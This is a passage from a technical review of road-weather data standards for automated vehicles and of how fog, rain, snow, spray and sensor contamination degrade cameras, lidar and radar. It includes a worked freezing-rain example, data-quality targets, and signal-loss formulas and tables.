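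A recording can have both OpenLABEL tags and Open Simulation Interface messages, but linking an object in one to the same object in the other needs an agreed method. In *Current enrollments*, ASAM invited companies to join a project on this by 8 October 2026.

OpenODD, the language for ODDs, was still a concept paper when ASAM set out the rules on complete and binary boundaries. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of the standard on 3 April 2025. It defines a data model with rules that include or exclude conditions. Engineers can write the result in YAML (a human-readable text format), a spreadsheet or OpenSCENARIO DSL, and translate between these formats. The model also covers the target and current operational domains, so the same vocabulary can describe a vehicle's limits, a city's climate and the current weather.

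The weather attributes come from whichever taxonomy the engineer uses, so an ODD can omit freezing rain or spray. At least one large manufacturer has started to use the standard. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that, at an ASAM seminar in 2026, Volkswagen engineering manager Andreas Richter described its implementation at MOIA America, the group's automated-mobility affiliate.

### Formats for live reports

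In the United States, the usual standard for roadside weather stations is NTCIP 1204, now in its fourth version. It defines the values that a traffic centre can request from a station. Rain rate (`essPrecipRate`) is in tenths of a gram per square metre per second, where one unit equals 0.36 mm/h. Visibility (`essVisibility`) is in tenths of a metre, and road temperature (`essSurfaceTemperature`) is in tenths of a degree Celsius. Each of these values has a reserved number for an error or missing reading, and software that doesn't check for it may treat a broken sensor as extreme weather.

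Two further fields contain classes. `essSurfaceStatus` has values such as `dry`, `wet`, `chemicallyWet` (wet with de-icer), `frost` and `iceWarning`. `essPrecipSituation` combines a type of precipitation with its strength, as in `rainSlight` or `snowHeavy`. It has values for frozen precipitation, which is already solid when it falls, but none for rain that freezes on landing, so a reader has to infer freezing rain from the temperatures.

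Traffic centres in Europe exchange information in DATEX II, the EN 16157 series of standards. Its *WeatherRelatedRoadConditionTypeEnum* has 32 values for road conditions, including `freezingRain`, defined as a severe skid risk from rain that freezes on a road below zero. Three of the values for water have limits based on the thickness of the film over a sensor: `moist` starts at 0.01 mm, `wet` at 0.2 mm and `streamingWater` at 2 mm. Other parts of the standard carry measurements, including precipitation in mm/h and road surface temperature.

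The list is so long that two centres may publish different values for the same conditions. An iced bridge, for example, could reasonably be `freezingRain`, `blackIce`, `glaze`, `ice` or `iceBuildUp`. The entries `snow`, `freshSnow` and `rime` all have the same definition, fresh snow with little or no traffic yet. This is almost certainly a copying error for `rime`, which is a deposit of ice. A few entries concern only footpaths, so software that searches for the letters "ice" or "icy" could stop a car because a footpath is slippery.

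Several versions of DATEX II are in use at once. Finland's traffic data service added version 3.7 feeds in August 2026, according to Digitraffic's *Road traffic messages now available in DATEX II 3.7* (2026). It kept its 3.5 feeds and planned to deprecate version 2.2.3 on 20 October.

A traffic centre or a vehicle can warn nearby drivers with a DENM, a Decentralized Environmental Notification Message. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, defined it in EN 302 637-3 and updated it in TS 103 831. A DENM gives the detection time, the event's position and estimated position error, and how long the warning is valid. If the sender sets no duration, the warning lasts ten minutes. The message also has an `informationQuality` value from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest), with 0 for unavailable.

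The reason for the warning is a cause code with a more specific sub-cause. Four causes concern adverse weather:

| Cause code | Meaning | Examples of sub-causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Poor adhesion | Ice, black ice, snow, mud, oil |
| 17 | Extreme weather | Strong winds, thunderstorm, blizzard |
| 18 | Poor visibility | Fog, heavy rain, low sun |
| 19 | Precipitation | Heavy rain, heavy snowfall, soft hail |

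The sub-causes for precipitation do not include freezing rain, so the sender has to report its effect on the road, usually as black ice. These codes also contain no rain rate. ETSI's shared dictionary of data elements does define one, `PrecipitationIntensity`, in millimetres of rain per hour, with separate values for "out of range" and "unavailable". ROS, an open-source project for robotics software, reproduces this definition. European vehicle messages can therefore carry a rain rate, but a receiver should not expect one in an ordinary ice warning.

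Vehicles can also send weather data themselves. SENSORIS, a specification managed by the transport partnership ERTICO, lets cars from different manufacturers upload sensor observations, including a category for weather, to a cloud service in one format. It suits a service that compares rough clues, such as moving wipers or wheelspin, from thousands of cars. A car 300 metres behind another on a bridge needs a faster way to receive the other car's observations, because SENSORIS data first has to pass through the cloud service.

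The American equivalent for radio messages is SAE J2735. Its `WeatherReport` structure takes the rain rate and precipitation situation from NTCIP 1204 and adds friction. A station's reading can be passed into it without conversion, but, like NTCIP 1204, it has no value for freezing rain. SAE J2945/3 sets requirements for road-weather applications that use such messages between vehicles and infrastructure.

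### Freezing rain on a bridge, from station to simulator

In this invented example, a station on a bridge measures rain at 1.4 mm/h at 06:10, with the air at −0.4 °C and the deck at −1.8 °C. NTCIP 1204 encodes the rate as 4 units, or 1.44 mm/h, which is close enough. The station reports slight rain and an ice warning.

The traffic centre collects the reading at 06:15. Its software combines the rain and temperature data and publishes `freezingRain` in DATEX II at 06:18. The network model divides the motorway at junctions, so the report applies to a 6 km section, although the bridge is 200 metres long.

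At 06:19 a roadside transmitter sends a DENM with cause code 6 and the sub-cause for black ice. A car receives it at 06:22 and reaches the bridge at 06:26, 16 minutes after the reading was taken. In that time the rain may have become heavier, or a gritting lorry may have treated the deck.

Months later, an engineer rebuilds the morning as a test in OpenSCENARIO XML. From the DENM alone, the engineer knows that there was black ice but not that it was raining. With the station's log as well, the engineer can enter the weather as `rain`, 1.4 mm/h and 272.75 K. The format has no value for ice, so the engineer has to choose a friction scale factor. No message in this chain contained a friction coefficient (the largest horizontal force a tyre can pass to the road divided by the load on it) on which to base that choice. The choice greatly affects a car's braking distance, which from 80 km/h is about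 250 metres at a coefficient of 0.1 and about 125 metres at 0.2.

The road condition also applies to the whole scenario, so the approach to the bridge becomes icy too. The engineer can change the condition when the car reaches the bridge, but that changes it for every other vehicle. A cleaner option is to set the friction of the bridge's lanes in the separate road-network file, usually in ASAM's OpenDRIVE format. The weather is then split between two files, and someone who copies only the scenario file will not get the bridge's friction setting.

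| Information | Station, NTCIP 1204 | Traffic centre, DATEX II | Warning, DENM | Test, OpenSCENARIO XML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensity | 1.44 mm/h | Kept only if the centre also publishes the measurement | Lost | Restored from the station's log, if it still exists |
| Surface state | Ice warning, −1.8 °C | `freezingRain` | Black ice | No ice value, so a chosen friction factor |
| Position | Sensor on the bridge | 6 km road section | Point with an error estimate | Whole scenario, unless the road file sets local friction |
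| Time | 06:10, if the centre logs it | Observation and publication times | Detection time and duration | Simulated time of day |
| Uncertainty | Codes for errors and missing values | Certain, probable or a risk | Quality from 1 to 7 | Lost |
| Source | Station | Named source | Number of the sending unit | Lost |

The table shows what each format can hold, but real messages may contain less because many fields are optional. The source is lost at the last step because, as the Open Simulation Interface documentation notes, its source field has no direct counterpart in OpenSCENARIO. Recording the source in the file's free properties would help an engineer who later finds a failure in this test tell whether the ice was measured or assumed.

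### Age, coverage and confidence

A car may receive two reports that are both classed as "black ice". One comes from a sensor on the bridge ahead and is two minutes old. The other is 40 minutes old and covers a 6 km section based on one reading somewhere along it. The car should respond to them very differently, but it can't tell them apart from the class alone.

The age of a road report matters because the surface can change faster than reports are updated. At 100 km/h a car travels 8 km in five minutes and 33 km in twenty. The relevant age is the time from the measurement until the car reaches that stretch of road, including the driving time after the message arrives. A centre that republishes the same reading every minute can make it look fresh, so the data must include the time of measurement separately from the time of publication.

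Coverage is a problem because each station measures only a very small piece of road. The film thicknesses in DATEX II refer to water over the sensor, while a car needs information about its whole lane, kilometres away. Operators also tend to put stations where conditions are worst, such as on bridges and in foggy valleys. Readings from the nearest station may therefore overstate the ice on an ordinary stretch of road, yet miss ice on an unmonitored bridge. Sensors on maintenance vehicles can fill some of the gaps by recording ice, water film and friction with a time and position, but they measure each place only when the vehicle passes.

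The most detailed proposal for the quality of such data comes from TM4CAD, a project on traffic management for automated vehicles that ran from September 2021 to March 2023 in a research programme of the European road directors. *Information exchange between traffic management centres and automated vehicles* (Kulmala, Kotilainen and colleagues, 2023) lists what automated vehicles would need in adverse weather and what road operators should aim for. The targets are for about 2035, when the team expects enough connected vehicles on the road to supply data themselves.

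| Measure, for adverse weather | Tentative need | Recommended target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service available | 99.9% of the time | 99% of the time |
| Delay before the operator accepts a new event | None | Under 5 minutes |
| Time between routine updates | As short as possible | Under 20 minutes |
| Data transfer from station to server | Under 10 ms | Under 100 ms |
| Location accuracy | Under 100 m | 100 m |
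| Stations | At each critical spot | At critical spots, otherwise every 50 km |
| Events published with the right type, time and place | As many as possible | 90% |
| Published events that are correct | As many as possible | 92% |

The targets fall well short of the needs, even for 2035. An availability of 99% allows 88 hours without service a year, compared with 9 hours at 99.9%, not counting short maintenance breaks in quiet periods. The yearly figure also does not show when failures happen. If a storm cuts power to the stations, the service will fail when vehicles need the data most.

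The transfer time has the strictest limit in the table but matters least for weather, because a car at 100 km/h moves less than 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. The five minutes before an operator accepts an event matter far more. The time limits apply to only 95% of cases, so one event in twenty may take longer. Kulmala and colleagues note that about ten minutes had been typical for many kinds of information, and that operators often knew an event's location only to within 0.5 to 10 km.

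The last two rows of the table indicate how often a vehicle would be misinformed. Of 100 real events, it would receive correct information about 90. A separate target allows 5 to go unpublished, which presumably leaves another 5 with the wrong type, time or place. Of 100 published events, 8 would be false. The target for measurements is less clear because the report's table allows 8% of road-weather readings to miss the required accuracy, but the report's text proposes 5%.

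Road operators can already check such figures by monitoring sensors for faults, viewing the road through cameras, or comparing a sample of reports with a more reliable source. The last method gives the best estimate of errors, but obtaining a reliable reference may require sending someone to inspect the road, for example to check whether a bridge is icy.

### Help from the road side

TM4CAD's main proposal is to send Level 3 and 4 systems the data they need to check ODD limits that their own sensors cannot check. In an example from Kulmala and colleagues, a vehicle approaching a fog bank cannot detect how thick the fog is. A weather station in the fog can measure the visibility and send the value to the vehicle, which can then compare it with its limit before it arrives. The project calls this distributed ODD attribute value awareness (DOVA), where "distributed" means that some values come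 from the vehicle's sensors and others from outside.

Under this arrangement, the road operator supplies values and the vehicle decides what to do. This is sensible because the same snow can affect a lorry, a four-wheel-drive car and a light car very differently, and their ODDs may differ too. An operator who declared a road "closed to automated vehicles" would stop some that could continue safely. Early warning also gives a vehicle more options. It can slow down, choose another route or, in a Level 3 car, ask the person to take over well before the fog, and stop in a minimal risk condition only as a last resort.

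The project's experts also rated how important different information is to automated driving systems (ADS), traffic managers and maintenance contractors on motorways, in traffic jams, adverse weather and roadworks. For an ADS in adverse weather, the experts gave the top rating to 19 of the 20 environmental attributes, including rain rate, ice, friction and flooding. The ratings show how much information might be useful to a vehicle, but they give little guidance to an operator who can afford only a few sensors.

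The experts list visibility twice, once for visible light and once for the infrared light that lidar uses. OpenSCENARIO XML has one visual range for fog, and the Open Simulation Interface has one visibility class, so neither has a separate place for the lidar value. The experts also rated the cost of providing data. For the traffic manager, puddle data has a high extra cost and low safety importance, while for the ADS developer it has a low extra cost and high safety importance.

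Eight representatives of ADS developers answered a survey that tested these ratings. For every attribute, at least half agreed with the project. But one respondent gave low priority to more than 90% of the attributes. Kulmala and colleagues suggest this may be because developers could not be sure the information would be reliable. Opinions differed somewhat on some attributes, including wet roads and friction. Developers pointed out that these conditions change quickly and that measurements of them vary. The respondents were few and belonged to a research consortium, so the survey cannot establish what the industry as a whole would accept.

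The developers were also concerned about responsibility for crashes. They expected it to remain with them if outside information contributed to a crash in automated mode, which would make them answerable for data from sensors they do not own or maintain. The project favours having a neutral third party that all sides trust, possibly a public-private partnership, collect and check the data. The government would commit to supplying information to an agreed specification, which would clarify who has to provide what but would not by itself shift liability for a crash.

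The format for exchanging ODD attributes is also unsettled. Kulmala and colleagues consider the DATEX II data model poorly suited to the task, although it could be adapted. They expect countries to agree first on a national minimum of data. A vehicle that crosses a border might then stop receiving friction values, even on the same motorway in the same snow.

### When the feed is late or absent

Many developers would object that a vehicle's safety cannot depend on a feed that may be late or absent. A car on an icy bridge has to cope with the ice whether or not a message arrives. The message is only a convenience if the car can do this unaided, and for a car that needs the message, 88 hours a year without service and one event in ten missing or wrong are too many.

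The objection is strongest against a design that assumes the road is safe when no warning arrives. A vehicle that has received no ice warning may be on a dry road, but it may also be out of radio range, on a road without stations, or in the first five minutes of freezing rain. A station's code for a missing reading and the "unavailable" value in ETSI's dictionary distinguish "no rain" from "no data", but they don't help if the whole message is missing.

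TM4CAD partly addresses dependence on outside data by making the connection itself an ODD attribute. An ADS that needs outside data to detect fog would then have a limit such as "we allow operation only with a weather report less than five minutes old". When the report is too old, the vehicle is outside its ODD, just as if fog had arrived, and has to hand over control or stop. This makes the dependence safe in principle, provided the vehicle can still carry out the fallback without the feed. It also makes the service less available to passengers, and a regional network failure could take every such vehicle out of service at once.

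A less ambitious use of outside data avoids most of these problems. Developers told the project that data from within a vehicle's sensor range could back up its own measurements. Data from beyond that range could extend the area in which the system operates, but only if the system can establish that the data are true. A careful design would probably let an outside report tighten the vehicle's limits at once, for instance by lowering its speed before the bridge, but would not let an outside report of "dry" override the vehicle's own evidence of ice. False warnings could still cause problems, since about 8 in 100 published warnings would be false under the 2035 targets, and a vehicle that stopped for each of them would create a new hazard.

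Security certificates can show that a message came from an authorised sender, but a genuine station with a dirty sensor can still send wrong data in a correctly signed message. Kulmala and colleagues therefore treat reliability as a separate property, which the supplier would have to demonstrate against functional-safety requirements.

The project's plan also has a timing problem. It expects early automated vehicles to need the most help from the road because their ODDs will be the narrowest, but its quality targets assume that many connected vehicles are already reporting slippery spots and accurate positions. The first automated vehicles will have to drive with today's feeds, so capable on-board sensors are a more realistic basis for their safety, with road reports giving advance notice of conditions beyond the sensors' range.

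## What rain, snow and fog do to cameras, lidar and radar

A vehicle that cannot count on road reports has to rely on its own cameras, lidar and radar, and bad weather can impair all three. Fog, rain and falling snow fill the whole path between a sensor and an object, while spray forms a short cloud behind another vehicle. Water, ice and dirt can also settle on the sensor. A car can leave a fog bank or drop back from a lorry, but dirt on a lens remains until something cleans it off.

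### Cameras

Fog droplets scatter part of an object's light out of the camera's line of sight and scatter daylight into it, so distant objects look pale and flat. The usual haze model combines both effects. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, used it to add fog to images from CARLA, a driving simulator:

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*)

- *I* is the brightness that the camera records at a pixel.
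- *J* is the brightness the same pixel would have in clear air.
- *A* is the brightness of the fog itself, lit by the sky.
- *t* is the transmission, the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.
- *d* is the distance to the object in metres.
- *β* is the extinction coefficient, the rate per metre at which droplets remove light from the beam.

The meteorological optical range, *V*, is the distance at which 5% of the light remains, so the coefficient *β* equals ln 20 divided by *V*, or about 3/*V*. When *V* is 50 metres, *β* is about 0.06 per metre.

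Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a pale wall. On a scale from 0 to 1, the coat has a brightness of 0.1 in clear air and the wall 0.5, while the fog has a brightness of 0.8. From 25 metres away in this fog, the camera records 0.64 for the coat and 0.73 for the wall. From 50 metres, it records 0.765 and 0.785. In an ordinary image with 256 evenly spaced grey levels, the difference between coat and wall shrinks from about 102 levels in clear air to 23 at 25 metres and 5 at 50 metres. Software can stretch those 5 levels over a wider range, but this amplifies the image noise by the same factor.

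The model suits daytime fog best because it treats the fog as equally bright across the whole image. At night, much of the light comes from headlamps, and the fog is brightest near them. For *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) recorded a white compact SUV driving towards fixed sensors from 20 metres away in an indoor test hall. Their night images were brightest in fog with a visibility of about 8 metres, because the droplets scattered the vehicle's lights over much of the frame.

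The same team found that contrast across the whole image was highest in daytime fog, even though fog gave the blurriest daytime images. Bright fog next to dark parts of a hall can raise whole-image contrast while the contrast between a car and its background falls. A single contrast value per image is therefore a poor measure of how much the camera can detect.

Raindrops are larger and fewer than fog droplets, and they appear as streaks and flicker instead of an even veil. Heavy snow also makes image brightness fluctuate and can hide the outlines of objects, according to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021).

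Glare can occur in clear air. When sunlight enters the lens directly or reflects off a wet road, the affected pixels reach their maximum value and record white, and later processing cannot recover the lost detail. *SemanticSpray++* (2024), a dataset of drives on a wet airfield, includes frames in which these white patches hide the vehicle ahead. Cameras with a high dynamic range, which record very bright and very dark areas in the same image, lose less detail.

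A drop on the lens or windscreen bends the light that passes through it. Because the drop is too close for the camera to focus on, it blurs an area of the picture much larger than itself. Zhang and colleagues warn that a single drop can disable a camera. Wipers clear the windscreen but also cross the camera's view, as some frames in *SemanticSpray++* show.

### Lidar and missing points

Lidar supplies its own light, which has to cross the fog twice. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, give the received power for each pulse. For a solid surface, its peak value comes to:

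*P* = *C* × *P*₀ × *ρ* / *R*² × exp(−2*αR*)

Here *P*₀ is the peak power of the outgoing pulse, *ρ* is the share of light that the surface reflects, and *R* is the distance in metres. *C* is a constant for the lidar's optics, and *α* is the extinction coefficient at the laser's wavelength. The exponent includes a 2 because the light travels the distance twice. In clear air *α* is practically zero, so the exponential term is practically 1 and only the distance and the surface matter.

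The table applies both formulas to the three fog densities in *FogDrive*. It assumes that *α* equals *β*.

| Optical range | Extinction per metre | Camera contrast left at 25 m | Camera contrast left at 50 m | Lidar return left at 25 m | Lidar return left at 50 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 64% | 41% | 41% | 17% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 47% | 22% | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 22% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

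The lidar columns give the strength of each return relative to the same return in clear air. The *R*² term weakens distant returns further. In the densest fog, a return from 50 metres is about 80 times weaker than one from the same kind of surface at 25 metres, compared with 4 times weaker in clear air.

The assumption that laser light and visible light fade at the same rate in fog has some experimental support. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) cites a laboratory study that found no dependence on wavelength between 600 and 1,500 nanometres when visibility was below 500 metres. However, the study used a very small chamber, and its range includes the common 905-nanometre lasers but not the 1,550-nanometre lasers in some newer units. *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance*, from the British trade association TechWorks, describes field tests in which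 heavy snow appeared to affect a 1,550-nanometre lidar more than a 905-nanometre one. This is plausible because water absorbs more light at the longer wavelength, but it needs to be confirmed by other tests.

A lidar records a point only if the return stands out from the electronic noise, so weak returns leave gaps in the point cloud. According to their specifications, two of the lidars that Bijelic and colleagues tested can detect a surface with 80% reflectivity at 120 metres in clear air and a surface with 10% reflectivity at 50 metres. If signal strength alone sets these limits, they fall to about 26 and 17.5 metres, according to the equation, in fog with an optical range of 50 metres.

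Measurements in a fog chamber at Clermont-Ferrand in France fit this estimate well. A person walked away from four lidars with a panel 50 centimetres square that reflected 90% of the light. When the optical range was below 40 metres, all four lost the panel well before 25 metres. The equation gives about 22 metres at an optical range of 40. The panel was damp, which probably made it easier to detect, so a dry one might disappear sooner. (The lidars are older models, but newer ones also have to keep their laser power safe for people's eyes.)

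Other controlled tests used different targets and much denser fog:

| Weather | Target | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog, optical range 17 m | Person or mannequin | Very few points, at 13 m | Zhang and colleagues |
| Fog, optical range 162 m | Person or mannequin | Detectable from 47 m | Zhang and colleagues |
| Rain, 30 and 80 mm/h | Person, car and reflective targets | Detected at 24 m at both rates, with different amounts of noise | Zhang and colleagues |
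| Fog, visibility about 8 m | Floor of the test area, up to 20 m away | About 2,000 points, compared with 14,000 when dry | Sezgin and colleagues |
| Rain, 16 or 98 mm/h | Floor of the test area, up to 20 m away | About 8,000 points, compared with 14,000 when dry | Sezgin and colleagues |

Sezgin and colleagues call 16 mm/h light rain, but PAS 1883:2020 classes it as heavy and 98 mm/h as violent. Their results therefore give little information about drizzle. Puddles caused much of the loss of floor points in rain, because they deflect the laser beam away from the sensor instead of scattering some of it back. A wet road can cause the same loss after the rain has stopped.

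At the Japanese test facility that Zhang and colleagues describe, most of the lidars detected the artificial rain from the sprinklers as vertical cylinders, which do not exist in natural rain. Rosenberger and Winner (2022), in *Environmental Conditions in Lidar and Radar Data*, present lidar recordings from natural weather, which help to check simulation models. However, engineers cannot repeat a natural shower to test a second sensor.

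### Lidar and false points

Fog also returns light of its own. This is backscatter, a signal that droplets or snowflakes return to the sensor. Hahner and colleagues treat the object as a hard target, which returns one sharp peak, and the fog as a soft target, which returns a little light from every metre of the path. The lidar receives the sum of the two. If it reports only the strongest peak, there are two possible results:

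- The object's peak is higher, and the lidar records the object at the correct distance but with a weaker signal.
- The fog's peak is higher, and the lidar records a point in empty air while the object behind it disappears.

The fog's echo is strongest within a few metres of the sensor. Very close to the lidar, the outgoing beam and the receiver's field of view do not overlap, so the receiver gets no light from the droplets there. The overlap is complete within about two metres on typical units. Beyond that, distance and extinction weaken the fog's echo quickly. In one calculated example, the echo from thick fog was stronger than the echo from an object 30 metres away.

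As a result, the false points depend on the scene as well as on the fog. In a real recording with a hill on the left and open space on the right, the false points appeared only on the right. The hill was close enough to return a stronger peak than the fog, but nothing on the open side was. Fewer false points on one side of a car therefore do not mean the fog is thinner there.

Many lidars can also report the last return of each pulse, which is more likely to come from a solid object. This helps, but Hahner and colleagues still found many false points among the last returns. Bijelic and colleagues estimate that multiple returns and adaptive noise thresholds together add only a few metres of range. They also found that the lidars' automatic control used on average only the fifth of seven power levels in fog. They suspect that strong echoes from nearby droplets caused it to set the power too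 low.

Large and small fog droplets can produce the same visibility but different amounts of backscatter, so the number of false lidar points depends on droplet size as well as visibility. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculated backscatter from droplet sizes instead of from visibility, and obtained more false points in moderate and strong fog. At an optical range of about 13 metres, all the lidars in the Clermont-Ferrand chamber did worse with small droplets than with large ones. In thinner fog, they did equally well or better with small droplets.

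Snowflakes are much larger than fog droplets, and a lidar can record each one as a separate point. Cars also stir up snow from the road. In tests in Finland and Sweden that Zhang and colleagues review, this swirling snow left gaps in the point cloud in front of and behind the test car. A Canadian dataset shows similar gaps when no car is directly ahead, although snow or meltwater on the lidar's window could also explain those. Cold can affect the electronics too. One common lidar is rated to operate only down to −10 °C, and a temperature change from −20 to +60 °C can shift distance measurements by about a metre.

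### Radar

Radar at 77 gigahertz uses waves about 4 millimetres long. Fog droplets are 1 to 40 micrometres across, at least a hundred times smaller, so the waves pass through fog with almost no loss. Raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, close enough to the wavelength to absorb and scatter a noticeable share of the signal.

The standard formula for this loss comes from ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005), a recommendation by the UN agency for telecommunications:

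*γ* = *kRᵃ*

In this formula *γ* is the loss in decibels per kilometre, and *R* now stands for the rain rate in mm/h. The coefficients *k* and *a* depend on the frequency and on the polarisation, the direction in which the wave's electric field oscillates. At 77 gigahertz with horizontal polarisation, *k* is 1.1320 and *a* is 0.7177. For a car 100 metres away in rain of 50 mm/h, the calculation is:

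1. 50 to the power 0.7177 is 16.6.
2. Multiplying by 1.1320 gives a loss of 18.8 dB/km.
3. The signal travels 0.2 kilometres there and back, so it loses 3.8 dB.

With vertical polarisation, the loss is 3.6 dB. About 42 to 44% of the radar signal's power remains in this very heavy rain, whereas the lidar return from 50 metres in dense fog kept 0.25%, a loss of 26 dB. The strength of a radar echo also falls with the fourth power of distance, so a small reduction in range makes up for the rain loss. A radar that could just detect an object at 100 metres in dry air could still detect it at about 84 metres in this rain. The rain loss grows with path length, however, and reaches about 9 dB for an object 250 metres away.

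Zhang and colleagues estimate that snow falling at 10 mm/h weakens the signal by about 6 dB/km, or 1.2 dB over a 200-metre path. Wet snow weakens the signal more than dry snow because it absorbs more and has larger flakes.

These figures cover only attenuation, the weakening of the signal along its path. Rain also produces unwanted echoes, called clutter. In the tests by Sezgin and colleagues, the radar detected the approaching SUV in every condition, although with fewer points in heavy rain. It also detected raindrops up to 5 metres away at 16 mm/h and up to 11 metres away at 98 mm/h.

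The amount of clutter depends on the radar's design as well as on the rain. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes how beam width and pulse length affect the strength of the object's echo relative to the rain's. A wider beam or a longer pulse takes in more drops at once. Clutter matters most when detecting people and other small reflectors. Radar's speed measurements help to distinguish a moving car from falling drops, but a slow object nearby is harder to distinguish because its speed may be within the range of the drops' speeds.

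Some radar clutter is unrelated to weather. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (Kopp, Kellner and colleagues, 2021) describes signals that bounce off guardrails or concrete walls, reflect under a lorry's body, or travel back and forth between two vehicles. These signals create false objects, and a vehicle relying on radar in fog has no clear camera image to check them against.

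Coarse angular resolution limits radar further. The test car in *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* had a radar with an angular resolution of 1° at long range and 4° at close range. At 100 metres, 1° covers 1.7 metres, about the width of a car. The radar might therefore detect a stationary vehicle ahead in fog without determining whether it is in the lane or on the hard shoulder. The lidars on the same car had a resolution of 0.3° or finer, and the camera had a resolution of 0.02°, which covers 3.5 centimetres at 100 metres. Some newer radars have finer resolution and also measure height.

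Radar's reputation for working in any weather is largely justified for fog, but the evidence is weaker for other conditions. Possenti and colleagues found much less research on radar faults than on camera and lidar faults. Simulated datasets cannot fill this gap. Panwar and colleagues added fog to their camera and lidar data but deliberately left the radar data unchanged. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) did so for rain as well, because no validated models of radar degradation were available. This avoids inventing errors, but tests on such data cannot show how well radar works in bad weather, because the radar data include no weather effects.

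### Spray

Spray needs only a wet road, so it is much more common than dense fog. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* estimates that conditions for spray occur about 100 times a year in northern America and Europe, compared with 12 times for dense fog. The tests used a car fitted with a pump, a water tank and nozzles that produced a repeatable cloud of spray. This makes results from different sensors easy to compare, although the droplets may differ from those that tyres throw up.

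The spray cloud was 13.5 metres long at 60 km/h and 22 metres at 100 km/h. In one test, the spray car overtook the test car at 70 km/h and pulled in ahead of it, while the test car was driving at 60 km/h. A human observer judged the camera image too poor to steer by for three to four seconds, even with the wipers at full speed. The test car travels 50 to 67 metres in that time. When the overtaking car was 20 km/h faster, it moved away sooner and the blockage lasted about a second.

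Most of this blockage came from water on the windscreen. The camera worked much better once the test car was outside the cloud, even though the spray was still in the air ahead. The radar detected the leading car throughout, so the team took no detailed radar measurements and could have missed a smaller effect.

Static tests with the spray car 10 metres ahead separated the effects of airborne spray from those of water on the sensor more clearly. One lidar spins its whole housing, which throws off the drops. Its average number of points rose from 4,993 in clear air to 5,480 in fine spray, but the spray itself returned the extra echoes, so the higher count does not mean that the lidar worked better. The other lidar had a fixed cover and no cleaning system. Its average fell from 2,015 points in clear air to 1,001 in coarse spray and 128 in fine spray. The team thinks that heavy drops ran off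 the cover while fine ones stayed.

### Water, snow and dirt on the sensor

Water on a lidar's window can weaken the signal more than rain in the air. In research that Zhang and colleagues review, raindrops in the beam's path had almost no effect on a lidar with a small aperture, but drops on its window removed 25 to 50% of the signal, and small drops removed the most. Condensation can form even smaller drops, so a lidar may lose more than half its signal on a damp morning without rain.

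Cameras outside the cabin have no windscreen wiper. Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, tested such a camera in December rain with an air jet that cost less than 100 euros. The jet raised the share of frames in which software found a pedestrian from 8.3% to 41.6%, still well below the 100% found with a dry lens.

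Wet, sticky snow can cover sensors within seconds. In *Are We Ready for Snow-tonomous Driving?*, Aksoy presents recordings from ROADVIEW, a European project on automated driving in harsh weather, in which the lidar and camera data became much worse in 8.5 seconds. The radar data also worsened, but more gradually. Snow that melts on a camera's window can refreeze into an opaque layer.

Radars usually sit behind a plastic cover, which can collect a film of water. Sezgin and colleagues suggest that this film may explain why their radar returned fewer points from the SUV in rain and fog. Liquid water absorbs 77-gigahertz waves much more strongly than ice does, so an icy cover may block more of the signal once the ice begins to melt.

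Dirt stays on a sensor because it does not run off like water or melt like snow. In one test that Zhang and colleagues cite, an even layer of dust on a lidar's surface cut its maximum range by 75%. Road salt and mud can also build up on a sensor, even in dry weather.

### Failures that sensors share

Extra sensors help most when they fail at different times. Suppose a camera and a lidar each fail for 1 hour in every 100 hours of driving. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together for about 1 hour in 10,000. If fog causes all the failures, both sensors fail in the same hour, and the second adds no protection.

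Bad-weather recordings show how often a camera may need this help. *RAF* (2026) sorted the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a driving dataset, by how clear the camera image was. It was clear in 21 sequences, partly blocked in 28 and completely blocked by snow, rain or fog in 9. Lidar and radar may also have been degraded in those 9. K-Radar's makers sought out bad weather, so these proportions do not apply to ordinary driving.

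Zhang and colleagues rate the effect of each condition on each sensor from 0 (negligible) to 5 (severe). Fog with visibility below 500 metres is rated 4 for cameras and lidar and 0 for radar. Contamination of the sensor surface is rated 5 for cameras, 3 for lidar and 2 for radar. Cameras and lidar share most of their weather failures because both use light, so radar is the main backup when rain, snow or fog is in the air. When slush covers the sensors, cleaning and heating them may help more than adding another sensor that would also be covered.

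| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Help from the other sensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense fog | Loses contrast | Loses distant points, gains false ones nearby | Hardly affected | Radar remains, with coarse resolution |
| Heavy rain | Blur and lower contrast | Fewer points, some false ones | Some signal loss, clutter nearby | Partial, mainly from radar |
| Falling or swirling snow | Flakes hide outlines | False points and gaps | Small loss, larger in wet snow | Mainly from radar |
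| Spray in the air | Loses contrast around the vehicle ahead | Trail of false points | No visible effect in tests | Radar remains |
| Low sun or glare from a wet road | Overexposed areas | Usually slight | None | Lidar and radar remain |
| Water on the sensor | Blurred or blocked | Weaker signal, or nearly all points lost | Weaker signal | Limited if all covers are wet |
| Wet snow on the sensor | Much worse within seconds | Much worse within seconds | Gets worse more gradually | Radar, for a limited time |
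| Dust or mud on the sensor | Blurred or blocked | Much shorter range | Weaker signal, with little research | Depends on which sensors are dirty |

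## How a vehicle recognises the weather around it

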